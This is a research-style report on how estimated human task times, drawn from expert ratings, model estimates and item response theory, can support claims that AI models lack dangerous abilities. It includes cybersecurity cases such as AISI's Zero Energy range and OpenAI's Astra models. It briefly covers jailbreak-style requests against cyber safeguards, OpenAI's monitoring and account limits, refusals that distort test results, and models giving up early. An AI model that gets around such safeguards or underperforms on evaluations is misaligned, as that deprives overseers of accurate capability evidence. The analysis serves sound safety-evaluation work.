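Language models can estimate times for thousands of tasks at little cost. WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems, used such estimates in place of human times. Its creator couldn't afford to pay people to solve the problems, so in 2026 he asked four models how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach various scores. From their answers, he found that models' 50% time horizons had grown from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every five months.

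The doubling time is close to those from other benchmarks, but the horizons are much less certain. The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator estimated times for three of the problems before seeing the models' estimates, and his were three to eight times shorter. Scaling the models' estimates to match his would reduce the horizons by a similar factor. Nobody has timed people on the problems, so it is unclear which estimates are right.

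Anthropic compared Claude's estimates of working time with the actual times recorded for 1,000 tickets (descriptions of jobs to be done) from open-source software projects. The projects had also recorded the developers' estimates.

| Who estimated | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten timed examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

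Claude did well considering that it saw only each ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar jobs had taken. The ten anchor examples made its ranking slightly worse and its log-time estimates slightly better. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Underestimating long tasks is the dangerous error for an inability claim, because the proxies that strong models fail are usually long.

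Calibration could correct Claude's average error, but the correlation limits how much it would help with single tasks. Benton's formula gives the error that would remain after calibration. Measured in log time, the typical error of developers' estimates would be 26% smaller than if every ticket were assumed to take the average time. For Claude's estimates without examples, it would be only 11% smaller.

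METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a higher figure. GPT-5 read summaries of work that METR staff had done with an AI coding tool and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without it. Its estimates had a log correlation of 0.83 with 34 estimates by staff and were usually within a factor of two or three of them. But the staff had not done the work without AI, so these figures measure agreement between two sets of ratings. GPT-5's estimates were mostly longer, perhaps partly because the staff were judging work they specialise in.

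Language models are worse at predicting what students find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models questions from medical, English and SAT exams, along with the correct answers, and compared their difficulty estimates with real candidates' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, with 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. The more advanced models tended to overestimate students and to rate most questions as similarly difficult. Human experts often make the same mistakes.

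Li and colleagues then told the models to imagine a weak, average or strong student. No single description reliably helped, but averaging the estimates across all of them raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to averaging out noise rather than to the models imagining students successfully. When the models answered the questions while playing a weak student, their scores typically changed by less than one percentage point. Adding more models is not a simple solution either, because their estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

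Some researchers skip the estimates and use models as stand-ins for exam candidates. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that this approach systematically underestimated difficulty in a test of ten models on 1,031 questions from a Brazilian exam. The simulated candidates' results can preserve much of the questions' order of difficulty, but the candidates are too similar to one another, so the differences in difficulty come out too small.

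### Inferring human time from models' results

Instead of asking models about difficulty, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, infer it from which tasks they solve. They use item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. In their version, the probability that model *j* solves task *i* is

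*P* = σ(*a*ᵢ(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time horizon formula, *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability and *b*ᵢ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The remaining parameter, *a*ᵢ, is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. METR's tasks had a discrimination of 3.92, so a model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty has a 98% chance of solving it. For GDPval, a benchmark of office work with a discrimination of 1.10, the same model's chance is 75%.

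The abilities and difficulties have no natural unit. To convert difficulty to time, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to METR's tasks, which already had human times:

log(human time) = slope × *b* + intercept.

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder should take people about 11.5 times as long. The line was then used to predict human times for tasks from other benchmarks.

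The line explained 81% of the variation in METR's log times, but its predictions for single tasks could still be far off because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. If two-thirds of them took between one-twentieth and 20 times the median, the typical error for a single task would be a factor of 3.7.

On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the first solve time, although they explained only 45% of the variation. But a first solve time is the fastest team's time, while METR's times are for typical professionals. If typical professionals need ten times as long as the fastest team, predictions that match first solve times are about ten times too short for them. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 for direct estimates, the models seemed to overestimate the Cybench times, but their estimates may have been closer to what a typical professional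 would need.

The other checks also lack measured times for ordinary professionals. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions matched the labelled time ranges better than the two models' direct estimates did, but those labels are contractors' ratings. For machine learning competitions, the method mostly predicted 4–64 hours to win a medal and much less to submit a valid entry. These predictions are plausible, but nobody timed people on either task.

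Liu and colleagues also removed half of the results and re-estimated the task difficulties from the rest. The new estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. This shows that the method doesn't need every AI model to attempt every task, but it doesn't show that the predicted human times are right.

The straight line may also be wrong for some task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a difficulty score in that range can't be used to tell whether a task takes people two minutes or 30. They also see no reason to expect a straight line for tasks longer than those in METR's suite. In some fields, human time is only weakly linked to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it was a poor guide to AI success on tasks about understanding videos. Liu and colleagues justify the straight line partly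 by the exponential growth in METR's time horizons, so their finding that horizons double about every six months is not fully independent support for METR's trend.

### Why inferred times cannot support an inability claim by themselves

A developer who uses these inferred times to support an inability claim would be arguing in a circle. The claim needs evidence that a model fails the proxy tasks because they require abilities that people also find demanding. But the method assigns long human times to tasks because models fail them, even if the cause is unrelated to human difficulty, such as a confusing file format or too small a budget.

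This could happen with Cybench. Liu and colleagues limited each model to 15 rounds of action per attempt and acknowledged that some models may have refused requests for security reasons. Every failure caused by the limit or by a refusal makes a challenge appear harder, and therefore makes it appear to take people longer. A developer who then cited the long human time to explain the failure would be mistaking a restriction in the test for a lack of ability.

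Real tasks don't always follow the assumed pattern. In METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors, no model completed the task of adding simple comments to ten files. When Li and colleagues inferred the difficulty of exam questions from models' wrong answers, the rank correlation with students' results was only 0.13 for the medical exam and at most 0.39 for the others. More than 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students.

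Leaving the tested model out of the calculation would help only a little, because other models may share its weaknesses. The method is also least useful for the tasks that an inability claim depends on. Liu and colleagues excluded Cybench challenges that no model solved, because universal failure shows that a task is too hard for even the strongest model, but not by how much.

Inferred times can still help testers choose which tasks to time. If experts rate a task at one hour and models' results imply 20 hours, either the experts missed something or models have an unusual weakness, and timing a few people on that task would help show which is true. Testers should also time some tasks on which the two figures agree, since both can be wrong in the same direction.

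### Recording more than one kind of difficulty

Even an accurate human time may leave out much of what makes a task hard for AI. Two tasks can each take a person two hours, one because it requires a lot of routine code and the other because it requires an unusual idea, and a model may find the first much easier. A 2026 proposal would therefore have testers record several attributes of each task:

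- how long it takes people alone, and people working with AI
- what the human labour costs, and the combined cost of human and AI work
- how long a similar job takes in the real world, and what someone would pay for the result
- how much information a person had to give an AI when they did the task together

Testers would then check which attributes predict whether models succeed, since some plausible ones may not. For example, SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, records what clients paid for each job, but payment was a poor guide to difficulty.

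Combined cost is the proposal's preferred main figure. If a programmer who charges $100 an hour spends two hours on a task and uses $40 of AI services, the task costs $240. Cost can cover work by several people and accounts for differences in skill, because an expert's hour costs more than a beginner's. Measuring cost also solves a practical problem with human baselines, which is that many programmers no longer want to do long tasks without AI. They could instead work as they normally do.

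But the combined cost of the same task falls as AI gets cheaper and better, so testers would need to date each figure and keep separate sets of tasks for different periods. Combined cost also differs from human difficulty. An attacker with AI tools may resemble a programmer with AI tools more than one without them, so the figure is useful for estimating the cost of a real attack. But if the programmer used the model under test, the cost would already reflect that model's abilities, and the developer would again need a separate measure of how hard the task is for people.

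## When is a cheap rating good enough to support an inability claim?

An expert rating can support an inability claim if the difficulty margin is much larger than the likely error in the ratings. The margin needed depends on how wrong the ratings tend to be, whether the errors run in one direction, and how often the developer is willing to be mistaken.

### How large the margin must be

Suppose experts rate a proxy at one hour and the threat step at four, a difficulty margin of 4. Each rating is typically off by a factor of 3, meaning about two-thirds of such ratings are within a factor of 3 of the true time. The two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Because the margin combines both errors, it is typically off by a factor of *e*^(√2 × ln 3), or 4.7.

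The claim fails if the threat step is really the easier of the two. For a rated margin of *M* and a typical error of *k*, the chance of this is

Φ(−ln *M* / (√2 × ln *k*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With a margin of 4 and an error of 3, the formula gives Φ(−0.89), or about 19%. A margin of 16 reduces the chance to about 4%. A developer who wants it to be 5% needs a margin of 13, or only 5 if the ratings are typically off by a factor of 2.

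The formula assumes that the developer has no other information about which task is harder. If testers made the proxy by removing obstacles from the threat step, the threat step is almost certainly harder, whatever the ratings are. But if a developer compares the threat step with many proxies and reports the largest margin, that margin is probably partly due to error, and the true risk is higher than the formula's estimate.

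The bell curve also makes very large errors rare. If the typical error is a factor of 3, only about one rating in 40 would be off by a factor of 12 or more. But METR's contractors took about 12 times as long as the maintainers of the same code, so a rater who imagines the wrong kind of solver could easily make an error of that size.

### If ratings exaggerate the differences

Kwa and colleagues timed six SWE-bench Verified tasks. By the ratings, the long tasks should have taken 31 times as long as the short ones, but they took only 4 times as long. If ratings always exaggerated differences this much, the true margin would be the rated margin raised to the power ln 4/ln 31, or 0.4. A rated margin of 16 would then be a true margin of about 3, and the chance that the threat step is easier would rise from 4% to 24%.

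| Rated margin | Chance of wrong order, ratings off by a factor of 2 | Chance of wrong order, ratings off by a factor of 3 | Margin if ratings exaggerate as on the six tasks | Chance of wrong order with that margin, ratings off by a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 33% | 1.3 | 43% |
| 4 | 8% | 19% | 1.8 | 36% |
| 8 | 2% | 9% | 2.3 | 29% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 4% | 3.1 | 24% |
| 32 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 4.1 | 18% |

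With this much exaggeration, a developer would need a rated margin of about 560 to reduce the chance to 5%.

Six tasks are far too few to show that the exaggeration is general. The four short tasks' typical time could plausibly be from 6 minutes to 3 hours. At 6 minutes, a rated margin of 16 would really be about 12, and at 3 hours the "short" tasks would take longer than the long ones. The result also depends on how Kwa and colleagues converted the label "under 15 minutes" to a single time. If they had assumed a lower limit of five minutes instead of one, the margin of 16 would shrink to about 4.3, with a 17% chance of error.

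Exam judges usually make the opposite mistake and rate tasks as too similar, which makes the rated margin smaller than the true one. So a developer who hasn't timed anyone can't tell whether a rated margin of 16 is really 3 or 50.

### More proxies and more raters

Developers rarely rely on a single proxy. Suppose a model fails ten proxies with similar ratings, and the developer compares their average rating with the threat step's. Averaging reduces the random error for the proxies but not for the single threat step. With a rated margin of 4, the chance that the ratings give the wrong order falls from 19% with one proxy to 11% with ten, and even an unlimited number of proxies would reduce it only to 10%.

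Timing people on the proxy has the same limit. The average time from three successful attempts would typically be off by a factor of 1.6 if people vary as much as they seem to in METR's data. Replacing the proxy's rating with that average would reduce the chance of putting the proxy and the threat step in the wrong order from 19% to 12%. The remaining risk comes almost entirely from the threat step's rating.

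Adding raters for the threat step helps more, provided their errors are independent. With ten proxies and four raters for that step, the chance would fall to about 2%. But raters who trained in the same field and know the same famous attacks probably share some errors.

Shared errors can cancel all of these gains. Suppose the people who wrote the ten proxies all knew the solutions and rated their tasks at half the true difficulty. The rated margin of 4 is then really 2, and the chance of a wrong order with ten proxies is 27%, compared with 19% for one unbiased rating.

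If the same raters judge both the proxy and the attack, and underestimate the difficulty of each by half, the errors cancel out. But using the same raters does not guarantee this, because they may know how to solve the proxy and not how to carry out the attack. The labels for the six SWE-bench tasks all came from one labelling scheme, yet were far less accurate for short tasks than for long ones.

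### Why the right order is not enough

A model that usually fails the proxy may sometimes succeed at the threat step, even if the threat step is certainly harder. How often it succeeds depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which is the slope β in METR's time horizon formula. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives a typical slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length for its own tasks. Each doubling therefore multiplies a model's odds of failure by *e*^0.6, or about 1.8.

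Suppose a model succeeds on half of tasks that take people as long as the proxy. If the threat step truly takes people four times as long, the model would succeed on about 23% of tasks of that length. At 16 times as long, it would succeed on about 8%. If these ratios instead come from ratings of the two tasks, each typically off by a factor of 3, the figures rise to 29% and 14%.

Both a low success rate on the proxies and a large margin therefore matter. If the model succeeds on only 5% of proxies and the true margin is 4, the curve predicts success on 1.6% of tasks of the same length as the threat step. That rate may still be too high if an attacker can easily try many times.

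In some areas, human time is a much weaker predictor of difficulty for AI. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, a true margin of 16 would lower a model's success rate only from 50% to 27%. The slope can also change as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models did not do much worse on questions that take humans longer.

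Comparing different kinds of work is riskier still. METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen or web pages than for software and reasoning tasks. A model might fail a ten-minute proxy because it clicks on the wrong part of the screen, but still write attack code that would take a programmer an hour. The inability claim would then be false, even with perfect ratings and a difficulty margin of 6.

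Total hours can overstate the difficulty of a very long threat step, because the step may divide into shorter jobs. Cotra argues that people can divide a month-long software project into smaller jobs much more easily than an eight-hour one. If such division always worked, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. She doubts that it always does, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. But if an attack takes people 1,000 hours and consists mostly of separate 20-hour jobs, a 20-hour proxy does not give a useful difficulty margin of 50.

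### What rating errors do to a time horizon

Errors in task ratings also affect the horizons developers calculate from those ratings. Suppose a model's true 50% horizon is one hour. With a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Testers don't know the true task times, so they use ratings that are typically off by a factor of 3.

Some tasks rated at one hour take 20 minutes, and others take three hours. The model succeeds more than 50% of the time on the shorter tasks and less than 50% on the longer ones. These differences cancel out, so the 50% horizon is still about an hour.

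The differences don't cancel out for tasks rated at 12 minutes. The model's success rate is 80%, so it has little room to do better on tasks that are easier than their ratings, but it can do much worse on tasks that are harder. Its average falls to about 76%. The fitted slope drops from 0.6 to about 0.5, and the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about 9.

This error makes a model look less reliable than it is. AISI uses the 80% horizon for its main cybersecurity results, and nearly two-thirds of the tasks in its suite have only expert estimates. Noise of this size would make AISI's horizons about a quarter too short, but that is less than half a doubling.

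Noise in the ratings distorts the 50% horizon more when a model is near the limit of the test. The tasks with the longest ratings include many that experts rated too long, so a strong model does better on them than the ratings would predict. Suppose two-thirds of tasks take between one-twentieth and 20 times the median, and the model's true horizon is 20 times the median. Ratings that are typically off by a factor of 3 would then make its horizon look about 50% longer than it is, which is safer than making a strong model's horizon look too short.

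Kwa and colleagues tested how noise in human times affects their forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours). They multiplied each task's time by a random factor, based on how much their baseliners' times varied, and repeated this 10,000 times. They ran similar tests for the choice of tasks, models and methods. They considered the overall uncertainty fairly small, with an 80% interval about two years wide centred on mid-2029.

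Kwa and colleagues' test gave each task its own random factor, so the errors mostly averaged out. It could not show what would happen if experts had underrated every task, or only the long ones. They acknowledge that systematic biases might affect forecasts more than random errors do. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals only slightly, while an equally large error in one direction on every task changed the horizons more than twofold.

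### Errors as months of progress

If a developer overestimates a margin by a factor of *E* and models' horizons double every *D* months, the margin will run out *D* × log₂ *E* months sooner than the developer expects. An eightfold error is three doublings, which take about 14 months at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for cybersecurity in February 2026, or about 11 months at the 3.6-month doubling time in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

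| Error in the margin | Doublings | Months at AISI's pace | Months at METR's latest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| 8-fold | 3 | 14.1 | 10.8 |
| 12-fold | 3.6 | 16.8 | 12.9 |

Suppose a developer believes that the margin is 16 when it is really 2. At AISI's pace, the developer would expect the margin to last about 19 months before new models used it up, but it would last less than five. If progress were faster, the error in months would be smaller, but only because the whole margin would run out sooner.

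The pace is also uncertain. AISI had put the doubling time at eight months only three months before it estimated 4.7 months. With an eight-month doubling time, an eightfold error corresponds to two years of progress. Cotra's forecasts went out of date just as quickly. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best software horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours.

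A developer could therefore give an inability claim an expiry date, based on the smallest plausible margin and the fastest plausible pace. If a rated margin of 16 might really be 3, it could be used up in under six months at METR's latest pace. Even this may be too long, because a new version of the same model can be more capable. In AISI's first tests, Claude Mythos Preview left one of AISI's two simulated networks unsolved, but a later version solved it in three of ten attempts.

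### Irregular's hard challenges

In two cases from cybersecurity, models quickly became able to solve tasks that experts had rated as hard. The first is a private set of challenges that Irregular built using its SOLVE scores. The hard challenges should require advanced or expert-level security skills, such as combining several flaws in one attack or working out an undocumented network protocol. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on the hard challenges until mid-2025, then about 60% by late autumn.

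The ratings put the groups of challenges in the right order, since models had been improving steadily on the easy and medium ones before they made any progress on the hard ones. But the near-zero scores on the hard ones didn't indicate how soon models would improve on them. If "near zero" means 5%, then with METR's typical slope, reaching 60% would require about 5.6 doublings of models' horizons, or a 48-fold increase. Models had about five months, enough time for about one doubling at AISI's 4.7-month pace. One doubling would have raised the score only to about 9%.

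Something besides steady growth in horizons must therefore have contributed. Irregular credits better reasoning, better training data, and changes to scaffolding and tools. The hard challenges may also have required similar abilities, so models became able to solve many of them at about the same time. The comparison is rough because METR's slope comes from software tasks and each of Irregular's scores is an average over the best models of the time.

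Suppose a developer had ruled out expert-level attacks in spring 2025 because its model failed all the hard challenges. The claim might have been true for that model with the tools it had, but the developer could not have assumed it would stay true with better scaffolding. Nor could the developer have told from the score how close the model was to succeeding.

Irregular also reported that models still struggled to plan over thousands of steps, keep track of a network and recover from dead ends, and that long chains of attack were an effective barrier. But it warned against treating these weaknesses as "stable security assumptions". In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended company network.

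### AISI's hardest test network

The second case is Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI built to be much harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

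The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. A model starts connected to the network but has no account on the company's systems, and must recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research computers. AISI gave the models only this objective.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

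| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". This was a forecast of how long the range would stay too hard for AI, not an estimate of how long people would need to complete it, but an inability claim depends on the same kind of judgment. The people who made that forecast had built the range and tested many models.

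The success rate on a single range can change very suddenly from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, which means its true success rate is probably above 76%. A developer who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have had no reason to expect this.

The token budget also matters. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73 million tokens. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its suite of shorter tasks so that it can compare them over time. The same limit on Zero Energy would have stopped the median run after about 3% of the tokens it needed, and testers might have wrongly concluded that the model could not solve the range.

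The range was easier than its designers intended. Zorz lists several limitations, including a mistake in the network's settings that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and nobody was defending it.

These limitations weaken the evidence that the two newer models could break into a well-defended company. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, its failures are stronger evidence that it could not, because a model that fails an easier test is less likely to pass a harder one. Testers should therefore report flaws that make a proxy test easier, even when the model fails it.

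Other tests suggest where inability claims may still be possible. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. On Irregular's individual challenges, its scores were close to those of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
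| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The first two sets were almost too easy to show differences between the models, although Zero Energy separated them completely. The score for avoiding detection barely changed, and Zero Energy had no defenders to avoid. A claim that GPT-6 Astra would struggle against an alert security team is therefore more plausible than one that it could not break into the network at all. However, a 52% success rate is far too high to rule out the ability.

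AISI and Irregular seem to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra can attack hardened targets, but they may be using the word "hardened" differently. "Hardened" is itself an expert rating, and a small simulated network without defenders could be much easier to attack than the targets Irregular calls fully hardened.

### How developers rule out dangerous abilities

The same word appears in OpenAI's rules for deciding how dangerous a model is. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. While still testing Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Constantin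 reports that OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and that AISI considers its results on Zero Energy to support that rating for both Astra models.

The table compares OpenAI's initial conclusion with two inability claims described earlier, Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Developer and model | Conclusion | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
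| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Probably cannot replace the experts needed for novel weapons | Judgments by a small number of experts | Errors that the experts share |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cannot do severe harm by scheming | Failed proxy tasks and human baselines | Narrow tests and noisy baselines |
| OpenAI, Astra | Cannot rule out the Critical cyber level | Strong results in early tests | No inability claim, so safety depends on safeguards |

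OpenAI's conclusion requires the least precise difficulty figures. A rough rating is enough to justify treating a model as dangerous, because the developer only has to show that the margin is small or uncertain. If the rating is wrong, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards. To rule out the danger, the developer must show that the margin is large even after allowing for errors, and a mistake leaves people without protection.

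Developers can also test safeguards without knowing how hard an attack is for people. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around the model's restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who could try ten such requests would have a 59% chance of at least one success, if each had an independent 8.5% chance. OpenAI therefore also monitors the models' work and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk.

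### When to rate and when to time

A rating is good enough without timed trials if the margin between the proxies and the threat step stays large under pessimistic assumptions. Suppose a model fails almost every proxy that experts rate at eight hours, and the threat step is a six-month operation by a skilled team of ten, or about 10,000 working hours. The operation is therefore rated 1,250 times as long as the proxies. If the ratings exaggerate differences as much as they did on METR's six tasks, the true ratio is still about 18, and the chance that the ratings put the two in the wrong order is about 3%. The developer would still need to check that the operation isn't mostly a collection of eight-hour jobs.

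Smaller margins can be enough if the developer has evidence that the ratings are accurate. The same raters should judge the proxy and the threat step for the same kind of solver, and they should know the solutions to both or to neither. The developer should use timed tasks of similar type and length to measure how far off these raters usually are. If they are typically off by a factor of 2 and do not exaggerate differences, a fivefold margin leaves a 5% chance that they ranked the two tasks in the wrong order.

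A proxy must also involve the same kind of work as the task it stands in for, and the model should fail because the work is hard, not because it ran out of budget or refused. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 had given up too early in half of the 32 failed runs they examined. A better prompt or scaffold might have turned some of those failures into successes, even if experts had rated the tasks accurately. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, particularly as benchmarks include longer tasks. These plots can show whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI in the range that matters.

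Developers should time people if the margin is below about 10 and they have not checked their raters. They should also do this if the proxies depend on a trick, if the claim is about beginners but only experts have rated the tasks, or if different people rated the two sides. Timing matters most when a model has begun to solve some of the hardest tasks, because the claim then depends on the few that remain. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 METR tasks that Cotra lists as taking people more than eight hours, and never solved the other five.

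Timing only those decisive tasks costs much less than timing a whole suite. Three successful attempts at each of two eight-hour proxies would take 48 hours, or about 96 if half of all attempts fail. Those 96 hours would cost about $30,000 at the roughly $300 an hour implied by the earlier estimate for 32-hour tasks.

Developers can time people on the parts of the threat step that are safe to reproduce. If an attack requires a step that takes skilled people at least 20 hours, the whole attack takes at least that long, however experts rate the rest. The developer can then calculate the margin from two measured times. Timing cannot help if the model already solves every proxy, as Claude Mythos Preview did with AISI's six longest cybersecurity tasks. The developer must then either find harder tasks that the model fails, or stop relying on inability and show that the safeguards work.
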